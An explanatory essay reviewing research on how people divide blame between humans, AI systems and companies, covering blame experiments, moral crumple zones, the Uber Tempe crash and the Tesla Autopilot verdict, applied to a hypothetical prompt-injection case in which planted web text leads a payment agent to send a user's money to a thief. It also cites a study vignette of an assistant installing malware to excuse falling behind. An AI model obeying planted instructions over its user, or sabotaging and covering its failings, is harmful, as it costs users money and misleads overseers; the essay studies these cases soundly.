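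Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human actor affects only how people judge the other humans, since the AI's ratings hardly moved. Their last study, Study 5, makes this hard to accept. It left out the developer and described the AI as two components: a language model that interprets the request and plans the steps, and a tool that carries them out. No human was added, but Henry's blame rating for the harmless request fell even further, to 28.2. People who considered both components had two machines to blame, and apparently saw Henry as less important.

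When people rate each party's blame separately, adding another party to the list should in principle leave the other scores unchanged, but in practice it can lower them. Longer lists reduced Henry's blame only when he had asked for money. When he had ordered the crime, his blame stayed around 90 whoever else appeared. In the invoice case, we might then expect the attacker's blame to remain high however many companies the story mentions, while the user's falls as the list grows.

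When the AI was split into a language model that planned the transfers and a tool that made them, participants blamed the tool slightly more than the model (79.3 against 69.9) if Henry had asked only for money. In a prompt injection, the language model mistakes the planted text for an instruction. The payment tool then carries out the model's command, as it would for a genuine invoice. If people still blame the tool more, they are blaming the component that worked correctly, and perhaps the company that supplied it.

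### A rogue agent or an obedient one?

The AI in these stories either chose a harmful method for a harmless goal or followed a criminal's order. A tricked agent seems to have done both. It looks rogue to the user, who gave it an innocent task and lost money, but obedient to the attacker, who chose where the money went.

The two views lead to different predictions. If people see the agent as a rogue, it would get about 75 out of 100 and the user between 30 and 50, depending on who else appears in the story, based on Carro and Lagnado's figures. If people see it as an obedient machine, the attacker would get nearly 90 and the agent a little under 50. There is no figure for the user in the second case because the user was the criminal in the original story. Carro and Lagnado did not test a story in which one person gives the agent an innocent task and another slips in a harmful order.

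Which view people take may depend on the order in which they learn the facts. A user who finds that an agent has paid a stranger at first sees only an agent that went rogue, and may not learn for days that someone planted instructions on a page it read. By then the user may have told friends and complained to the company. In Alicke's account of blame, people tend to defend such early reactions, so the user might still partly blame the agent after learning about the attacker. A news report that opens with the attacker would instead draw early blame to the attacker.

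Neither comparison is close enough for us to trust the numbers. People should be more lenient toward the agent in the invoice case, because it made what looked like an ordinary payment, while the AI in the bank story knew it was breaking into accounts. But the tricked agent obeyed a stranger at its user's expense, and people may think this is worse than obeying its own user, as the AI did with Henry. An experiment could settle much of this by keeping the payment the same and changing only why it went to the wrong account: the agent misread the page, the agent followed planted text, or the user typed the wrong account number.

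### When the machine gets the same blame, or less

Other researchers have found smaller or different gaps between the blame people give humans and machines. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to the harm. Participants blamed an actor more if it had broken a norm, and this effect was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, when participants blamed one actor more, they tended to blame the other less, regardless of which was human.

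Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot able to make its own decisions. Stuart and Kneer also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether the season was dry, in which case many people fell ill from it, or wet, in which case nobody did.

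When people fell ill, participants blamed the employee and the company about equally, and the robot less. But whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered far more than whether Jarvis was the employee, the company or the robot. In all three cases, participants considered the act wrong only when Jarvis knew.

These findings conflict less than they seem, because the researchers asked different questions. Stuart and Kneer showed each participant a single actor, so a low score for the robot could not reflect a preference for blaming someone else in the story. Meier and colleagues put a human and a machine in the same story, but neither gave the other orders. In all but one version of Carro and Lagnado's story, either the human or the machine gave the other a task, so participants judged obedience as well as conduct.

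In the role swap, the party that chose hacking got more blame than the one that had only asked for money, which agrees with Meier and colleagues. A human who chose hacking got more blame than an AI that did, as Stuart and Kneer would expect. The human also got more blame than the AI when both broke a norm, which one would not predict from the results of Meier and colleagues. But they limit their conclusion to machines that people perceive as autonomous, and an AI that carries out an order may not qualify. The pattern could also differ by field, since Carro and Lagnado cite experiments in which people blame automated cars more than human drivers.

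The result about knowledge may be the most useful one for the invoice case. A tricked agent resembles the Jarvis who doesn't know about the pollution, which suggests that people will judge it more leniently than either version of the bank-robbing AI. But they may still think it should have known. Stuart and Kneer did not say whether Jarvis could have found out about the pollution, whereas checking where money goes is part of the job of an agent that handles it.

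Stuart and Kneer also found that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. They call this the inverse outcome effect, because people usually judge humans more harshly after a bad outcome. Of the several explanations Stuart and Kneer offer, they prefer that real harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it. The underlying worry, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, is that an autonomous machine may do harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible.

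The evidence for the effect is thin. The difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. If people blame a robot less so that they can blame the humans behind it, they might also be expected to blame Carro and Lagnado's AI less when a negligent developer was added to the story, but they blamed it almost as much. That test is imperfect because the story already included Henry. Stuart and Kneer suggest that the effect might not occur when the harm is financial, as it is in the invoice case.

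Carro and Lagnado present their results as evidence against a responsibility gap, because participants readily blamed the developer even when the AI had acted independently. This shows that people will find a human to blame, but philosophers who worry about the gap dispute whether that human deserves the blame, which the results can't establish.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

People may also blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind. In psychology, mind perception is how much someone sees an entity as able to think and plan, or as having feelings and a personality. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether mind perception makes people blame an AI more and the people and companies involved less.

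In Joo's first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, including one about software that labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. On average, they assigned 40% of the responsibility to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

This was only a correlation, so in the second study Joo varied the description of the AI. Some of the 163 participants read about an ordinary program that decided who would get vaccinated first. Others read that the program was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. Participants rated how much they blamed the AI and the company on separate scales from 1 to 7. Those who read about Tay saw somewhat more of a mind in the AI and blamed it more (3.03 against 2.36), but they did not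 blame the company any less. They rated the company's blame slightly higher (6.04 against 5.63), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the third study, Joo told 101 people about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child, and again asked them to divide the blame into shares totaling 100%. Giving the AI a name, a guitar and the ability to "make intentional decisions" raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2%, while the company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. Both differences were statistically significant only because Joo tested for a change in one direction, and neither would have been significant in a test that allowed for either direction.

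A humanlike description seems to raise blame for the AI, but the evidence that it lowers blame for the company is weak. The company's blame fell only when people had to divide blame into shares, so that raising one party's share meant lowering another's. If a deployer gives its payment agent a first name and a cheerful personality, customers may blame the agent more after a theft without blaming the company any less.

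Joo's participants were much more lenient toward AI than Carro and Lagnado's. Asking participants to divide blame into shares can explain only part of this, because the AI also scored low on Joo's separate scales. The stories probably matter more. Carro and Lagnado repeatedly told participants that the AI had acted on its own initiative, whereas Joo's AI sorted photos or ranked patients, which sounds like ordinary software working badly. Joo also collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. People who have since given AI agents real tasks may find it more natural to blame one, although no study here compares responses to the same story over time.

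### People who refuse to blame a machine

Averages can also hide disagreement about whether an AI can deserve blame at all. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) studied how 1,153 people reacted to AI systems whose decisions harmed someone. Participants who considered machines unsuitable for blame did not blame them, while the others blamed them as much as the humans involved. The fairness of the decision and the amount of harm it did had little or no effect on blame for the AI, but both affected blame for the humans. Fairness had more effect on blame for the developers, and harm had more effect on blame for those who used the system.

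This attitude may matter more than any detail of the story, but the evidence is partly indirect. Lima and colleagues tried to vary how autonomous the AI seemed, but participants' perceptions did not change. They found that the attitude was important by reading the reasons participants gave. The "users" in their research also differ from the user in the invoice case, because they apply an AI system to other people and are not its victims.

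Carro and Lagnado's ratings are consistent with a divided public. The AI that obeyed Henry averaged 47.4, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) of about 33. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, so the larger value means that many people answered near the two ends. Few people may therefore hold a view close to the average, and the tricked agent may likewise get almost no blame from some people and nearly full blame from others. Ratings of Henry when he had asked only for money vary about as much.

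Lima and colleagues also tested whether an AI's explanation of its decision affects blame. Simple explanations had no effect. An explanation that revealed open discrimination increased blame for the developers and users, but not for the AI. So if an agent reports afterwards that it "followed instructions found on the page", that explanation alone is unlikely to change whom people blame. If the report makes it look as if an obvious safeguard was missing, people could blame the company that deployed the agent more.

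### Wanting to punish something that can't pay

People can blame an AI without having a view on what should happen to it. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), Lima, Cha and colleagues asked 3,315 Americans about harm that an AI program, a robot or a human had caused in medicine or war. Participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans, on a four-point scale starting at 0. They thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54, against 1.92 for the humans). Seeing a mind in a machine may increase the wish to punish it, but many people evidently want to punish machines even when they see little mind in them.

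On average, the same participants disagreed that punishment would deter machines or give them what they deserved. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which an AI would need to pay compensation, and opposed giving machines the physical independence that criminal punishment would take away. A smaller group of 244 people, chosen to match the population, gave similar answers.

Participants thought a machine could learn from its wrongdoing, and Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to punish it in order to reform it. Their data give little support to this, because people who believed more strongly that a machine could reform did not want to punish it more. Those who expected punishment to deter or to deliver retribution did want to punish it more, though most participants expected neither. People may say "punish" when they mean that somebody should condemn what happened.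 Their answers to a survey question about punishing a robot don't show whether they mean this or want to see the robot suffer.

Participants also held the makers and supervisors responsible and thought they deserved punishment. They blamed supervisors more when the machine was supervised, and the manufacturer and the others involved more when it was fully autonomous. If the user of a payment agent counts as its supervisor, asking the user to approve each payment could shift responsibility toward the user, while letting the agent pay by itself could shift it toward the companies. However, the supervisors in these stories were not victims, unlike the user. Since a court can't collect money from an AI, any blame assigned to the agent would have to go to someone else before it could help repay the $2,000.

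### One agent's mistake and the reputation of the others

A theft through one company's agent may also change what people think of other companies' agents. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, told 720 people about an assistant at work that deliberately installed malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. The assistant was a chatbot for some participants and a human for others. In a comparison version, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

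Participants then rated how likely assistants of the same kind were to do immoral things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The misconduct raised the rating for chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93, and the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between these increases was not significant.

In a second experiment with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked participants to rate AIs and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was human, the rating for humans hardly changed (4.05 and 4.15). Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are, though they did not test this explanation.

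"Double standard" is a strong term for these results. Participants still thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally after reading about Ezal's sabotage. Their opinion of AIs had more room to get worse, and people may reasonably learn more from one story about an AI than from one about a human, since they have known humans all their lives. AI systems from different companies also share more weaknesses than unrelated people do, so if planted text fools one company's agent, it is sensible to worry about agents built on similar language models.

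Ezal meant to do harm, so the experiment may have little bearing on an agent that a thief has fooled. Manoli and colleagues describe an earlier series of 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues that is closer to the invoice case because it concerned errors. More than 3,000 participants read about mistakes in government welfare programmes, and they generalized from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one human's failure to other humans. If customers react to prompt injection in the same way, a company with strict payment controls will lose some of its customers' trust whenever a careless competitor's agent pays a thief, so it will have less commercial reason to be careful.

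## Moral crumple zones: blame that falls on the nearest human

Participants in an experiment learn at once what the user, the AI and the developer each did. After a real accident, the public usually hears first about the person at the controls and only much later, if at all, about how the machine's design contributed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this person often takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the human absorbs the blame and the technology is protected.

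### How control moves and responsibility stays

Engineers automate the routine part of a job and promote the machine as safer than the person who used to do it. They keep the person as a backup for the situations the machine can't handle, which are usually rare and confusing. That person gets less practice, spends most of the time watching, and has to take over when the job is hardest. But the rules still put the person in charge. American aviation regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although the autopilot now controls most of a typical flight.

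Certification adds to the problem because, according to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

Elish illustrates this with two accidents. In March 1979, maintenance workers at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because workers had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they judged its level from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the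 emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Within about two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that human error was mainly to blame. A presidential commission later wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures, though it also called for better control rooms. Elish points out that managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe the workers were trying to fix, and had kept the reactor running.

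The other accident is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly, and the computer stopped protecting the plane against stalling. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, which is the opposite of what a stall requires. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

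French investigators listed the crew's mistakes, poor feedback from the system and insufficient training among the causes. American news coverage focused on the confused pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

### What would count against the idea

Elish claims that people blame operators more than their share of control justifies, and that the way the system is built encourages this even if nobody sets out to find a scapegoat. She does not say that the operators did nothing wrong. Evidence against her would be accidents in which the operator had little control and people blamed the manufacturer.

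She herself gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If the technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine released a dose but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician gave another. The press reported a computer mistake, and the manufacturer faced many lawsuits.

Elish gives several reasons for the difference. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. The technicians could learn that something was wrong only from patients who felt pain. And the machine failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the automation at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 largely did. Moral crumple zones should therefore be most common after sudden, public accidents in which the operator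 could see some sign of trouble and the machine worked as intended.

These conditions make the idea easier to test, but Elish drew them from the same few accidents that they explain. She also chose her main examples because the operators had taken the blame, so we can't tell from those examples how often this happens. We would need to know how much blame the operators deserved before calling it misplaced, and she has no measure of that. Experiments with invented crashes can come closer to measuring it, because researchers can change how much control the driver had and keep everything else the same.

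### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

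| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, takes her for a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency, holds off braking for one second, gives no alert | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, plans to slow down gradually | |
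| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company trained its safety drivers for them. The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, and it relied on the safety driver to notice real emergencies.

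Uber had removed other protections. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but an independent test on a closed course also found that the car would stop in time or slow down considerably. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings.

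Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their inattention as contributing factors. The NTSB says it does not assign blame, but someone who reads only the first line of its conclusion could easily think it blamed Vasquez.

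Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the backup driver. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against her, as Elish notes. A year later, the county attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Her one-page letter does not explain why, so it is unclear whether she thought that Uber had done nothing criminal or that a crime would be too hard to prove. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame, because with only one person in the car a crash was certain to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road.

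The criminal case fits Elish's idea well, since the human beside the machine was the only one a court punished. The wider aftermath fits less well, because blaming Vasquez did not do much to protect the technology's reputation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019), and NHPR says that the crash forced other companies to slow their plans for driverless taxis. The NTSB concentrated its investigation on Uber's safety culture.

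### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. This driver-assistance system steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. She was killed and he was badly injured. McGee had expected the car to brake for obstacles, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict*.

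In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury awarded $329 million in total, including $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla also owes its third of the compensation, which is $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. McGee had settled with both before the trial.

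The jury gave Tesla a third of the responsibility but made it liable for about three quarters of the money. That money included punitive damages, for which the court told jurors to consider Tesla's financial resources as well as its misconduct and its knowledge of the danger, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). A poorer company might have owed far less for the same misconduct, so Tesla's share of the money doesn't mean the jurors blamed it more than McGee.

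Tesla maintained that McGee was solely at fault. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*, the company said his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. This argument resembles the logic of autopilot certification, in which a system that has handed over control can't be the part that failed. The jury evidently did not accept the argument as a full defence. *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (Condon and Fischer, 2025) reports that jurors held Tesla significantly responsible because its technology had failed, even though McGee admitted that his phone had distracted him.

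Tesla asked the court to throw out the award, arguing that the victims' lawyers had misled the jury by bringing up its chief executive, Elon Musk (Associated Press, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Carrier Management, 2026). The case then moved to a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive part to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

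It is hard to tell whether the verdict supports Elish. The jury assigned McGee twice as much responsibility as Tesla, but he may have deserved it, because he was speeding with his eyes off the road. The verdict does show that a careless driver does not necessarily take all the blame, though even that may not be typical, because earlier juries had sided with Tesla. In one of those cases, described in InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the company denied that its system had steered a car off a highway near Los Angeles and said that the driver had been drinking.

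### Careless people and careless designs

An obvious objection to the idea is that some of these people behaved badly. The pilots of Flight 447 were trying to save the plane, but Vasquez had a television show playing, and Uber's rules banned phones. The NTSB described an earlier 26.5-second look away from the road as deliberate. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on one phone while the show played on another. If they were right, Uber had helped to create the distraction, but she was still not watching the road.

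People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. People miss more failures when failures are rare, so supervision can get worse as a machine becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, cited those trips as the reason she felt able to look at her phone, and called the crash predictable.

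Complacency explains why attention drifts, but it doesn't force a driver to put on a television show. If nearly all other safety drivers watched the road, Vasquez's conduct was mostly her own failing, but if many did what she did, Uber had given people a job that few could do properly. Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018, but it checked so seldom that the true number could be much higher.

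The objection and the reply are compatible, because people can blame the driver fully and still blame the company. In the terms of Malle and colleagues' Path Model, Vasquez had a duty to watch the road and was able to do so. Uber could foresee that some of its drivers would stop watching, and it had the means to prevent this. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. If this case is an example of a moral crumple zone, that is more because Uber escaped blame than because Vasquez received it.

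### When the machine takes the blame instead

Blame can also shift from a person to the AI. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), Hohenstein and Jung had people hold text conversations, either in an ordinary messaging app or in one where an AI suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants held the other person less responsible if the AI had been suggesting replies, and they assigned some of the blame to the AI. They seemed to think it had pushed the other person into saying the wrong thing. When a conversation went well, they did not treat the AI as an actor.

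Very little was at stake in these conversations, and nobody expects a chat partner to supervise the app as a safety driver supervises a car. The AI also visibly interfered with what the person said, whereas Uber's software failed by doing nothing until it was too late. Carro and Lagnado's experiments had a similar result to Hohenstein and Jung's, since participants blamed the AI more than Henry when he had asked only for money. People may blame the human less when the machine seems to have acted on its own, and more when it relied on a person to step in.

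In the invoice case, the unpaid supplier is in a similar position to the person at the other end of a chat. If the user explains that an AI agent sent the money to the wrong account, the supplier may well blame the agent and think no worse of the user, but will still want the $2,000.

### The safety driver and the user of a tricked agent

The user in the invoice case could see much less than Vasquez. NTSB investigators found that the street lights were bright enough and that nothing blocked Vasquez's view of Herzberg from the moment the car detected Herzberg. The user never saw the planted text, because only the agent opened the page it was on. Even seeing the account number would not have helped the user much, because the user had asked the agent to find it and might have had nothing to compare it with.

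An attentive safety driver would have had a few seconds to react, but the user had no time because the agent paid before the user knew anything was wrong. If the agent had asked for approval, the user could have taken as long as they liked to decide, but the extra time would have helped only if they knew what to check.

Vasquez and McGee also agreed to different things. Vasquez took a paid job as a supervisor and had at least three weeks of training. McGee was only a customer, but drivers know they are supposed to watch the road, and Musk had said in 2015 that Tesla's drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. People use a payment agent to avoid making payments themselves. A deployer's terms may require users to monitor the agent, but accepting those terms is a much weaker agreement than taking a job as a monitor. The developer in Carro and Lagnado's study also expected constant supervision,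 and participants still gave Henry little blame for going shopping.

The user is therefore more like the technicians who operated the Therac-25, who also saw no sign of the harm while it was happening. If Elish is right about why the manufacturer took the blame in that case, the companies behind the agent should get more of the blame than the user. But none of her cases involved an attacker, and here people can also blame the thief.

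The user could still lose this advantage if people decide that the agent did not malfunction. The Therac-25 plainly failed to do what its designers intended, but an agent's deployer could argue that obeying planted text is a known limitation of language models, that it had warned its customers, and that the payment tool worked perfectly. Anyone who accepts this argument will look for the mistake in the user's decision to trust the agent with the money.

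## What driving experiments show about shared control

By inventing crashes, researchers can swap a human driver for a machine and see whether people assign blame differently, which is impossible with a real crash. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments of this kind, using cars with two drivers. The primary driver steers, while the secondary driver watches and is supposed to step in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either one can be a human or a machine. With Tesla's Autopilot, the machine drives and the human watches, while Toyota's Guardian system reverses the roles.

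In most of the stories, a pedestrian dies in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course until the secondary driver takes over and swerves into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver has made a mistake. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver heads towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both have made a mistake. In the first three studies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together. In the last two studies, the researchers asked only about blame.

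When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver. In Study 1, the driver who swerved scored about 64 points higher than the driver who stayed on course, and in Study 2 about 58 points higher. Whether the driver who swerved was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. The table counts only the people whose ratings went into this comparison.

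| Study | Participants | What was different about it | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Included cars with two human or two machine drivers | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Added cars with a single driver for comparison | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | The car had to hit either one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | The story looked like a newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Same article, but a nationally representative sample | 2.6 |

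This was not simply blame for failing to supervise, because the human got more blame when driving as well as when watching.

### Leniency towards the machine

Part of the gap arises because people judge a machine less harshly when it shares control with a human. In Study 1, a machine that drove towards the pedestrian scored 68.0 when another machine was supposed to be watching it, but 57.2 for the same action when a human was. A machine that failed to step in also scored 68.0 when the driver was a machine, but 53.4 for the same failure when the driver was human. In Study 2, a machine that drove alone scored 75.6, while one with a human watching scored 59.5.

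*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the same paper, found that people rated the human and the machine as equally competent, whether they gave their ratings before or after reading about the crash. Lower expectations of the machine therefore probably don't explain why participants blamed it less. Awad and colleagues don't settle on an explanation. They mention older research in which people preferred a voluntary human act to a physical cause when explaining an event, and people may see a machine as something between the two.

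### Why the gap shrank

The small gap in Study 3 is the easiest to explain. When every possible course would kill someone, participants were less sure that anyone had made a mistake. Hitting five people instead of one raised a driver's rating by only about 12 points, which left less room for a gap in blame between the human and the machine.

Studies 4 and 5 used the same article and question, so the story can't explain why the gap in blame between the human and the machine fell from 10.7 points to 2.6. Chance is also unlikely, since it would produce a difference this large between two such samples less than once in a thousand times. The main change was in who took part. Study 4 used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In the first two studies, which used the same site, the median age was 32 or 33 and over half the participants had a degree. For Study 5, the polling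 company YouGov recruited participants matched to the American population. Their median age was 49, and 30% had a degree. They blamed the machine about five points more than the participants in Study 4 did, and the human two or three points less.

The effect therefore had the same direction in a representative sample but was much smaller. The American public seems to blame the human and the machine almost equally when both make a mistake. Awad and colleagues warn that juries will be too lenient on manufacturers and that federal safety rules may have to compensate. Their representative sample weakens this warning, because jurors come from the general public, not from Mechanical Turk. Study 5 didn't include a car driven entirely by machines, so it can't show whether the public blames a machine less when a human shares control.

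### Experiments in which the machine gets more blame

Other researchers have found the opposite bias. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave participants several stories in which the only driver made a mistake and crashed. Some participants read about human drivers and others about automated cars. In two studies, with 198 and 317 people, participants blamed the automated cars slightly more overall for the same mistakes.

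The difficulty of the situation mattered much more. In the second study, drivers of both kinds averaged about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. People did not forgive a machine for mistakes in situations that are hard for machines, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get around a stopped vehicle, although Franklin and colleagues had expected them to.

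Participants said they had been more likely to expect a mistake from the machine, although they answered after reading about several crashes. Disappointment that the machine didn't drive better may therefore not explain why people blame it more. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard even while doubting that they can meet it. People who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, which fits this idea, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

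The extra blame may depend on not knowing what happened. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) asked 2,647 people to investigate a collision at a busy junction that injured the driver of another car. The story was vague at first, and participants blamed a self-driving car a little more than a human taxi driver (64.0 against 59.8). They then learned whether the self-driving car or taxi driver had wanted the crash, intended it, could have foreseen it, was good at driving and had tried to prevent it. Blame rose for both, and the difference disappeared. Trying to prevent the crash clearly reduced blame, even though the attempt failed.

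The same participants also blamed the company behind the self-driving car (68.4) and its programmer (70.9) more than the human driver's taxi company (34.8) and driving instructor (21.1). When a machine makes a mistake, people apparently blame those who built it and put it on the road much more than they blame an employer for a taxi driver's mistake.

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2021) showed 206 people 18 traffic incidents, and participants usually blamed the automated system more than a human who did the same thing. Stojilović and colleagues describe an exception, in which a car passed a stopped bus and hit people crossing in front of it. Participants blamed a human driver more in that case, perhaps because a human should know that people get off buses and cross the road.

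In experiments led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University, participants read about crashes involving cars that a human supervises. They blamed the automation and its manufacturer more, and wanted more compensation for the victim, when the automation caused the crash than when the human did. They also judged the automation's crash more serious, whether it injured or killed someone. Liu suspects that crashes caused by machines make people angrier and that this anger increases the blame, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021).

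### Why the results point in different directions

Much of the conflict disappears once the experiments are sorted by who appears in the crash and who made a mistake.

| Experiment | Who appears in the crash | Who made a mistake | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, missed intervention | Human and machine | Both | The human, by 3 to 17 points |
| Awad and colleagues, bad intervention | Human and machine | One of them | Whichever made the mistake |
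| Franklin and colleagues | Human or machine | The only driver | The machine, slightly |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Human or machine, plus another driver | Unclear at first | The machine at first, then neither |
| Liu and colleagues | Human and machine | One of them | The machine |
| Meier and colleagues | Human and machine, working independently | Varied | Whichever broke a norm |

People who read about a machine driving alone can judge only how bad its mistake was, but if a human shared control of the car, they can also compare the two and may decide that the human explains the death better. Franklin and colleagues could not have found this effect of comparison, because none of their participants saw a human and a machine make mistakes together.

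Meier and colleagues, however, put a human and a machine in the same story and didn't find the effect, so that alone isn't enough to produce it. Their humans and machines worked independently, whereas the human and machine in Awad and colleagues' study share the driving, and one is there to correct the other. People may expect more of the human when the two work as a team.

Liu's result is harder to reconcile with the findings of Awad and colleagues. Liu's scenario resembles a bad intervention, since only one party caused the crash, but Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference between humans and machines in such cases. The anger Liu describes should have affected their participants as well.

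In Awad and colleagues' studies, a clear mistake changed the ratings by about 60 points, while whether the driver was human or a machine changed them by 17 at most.

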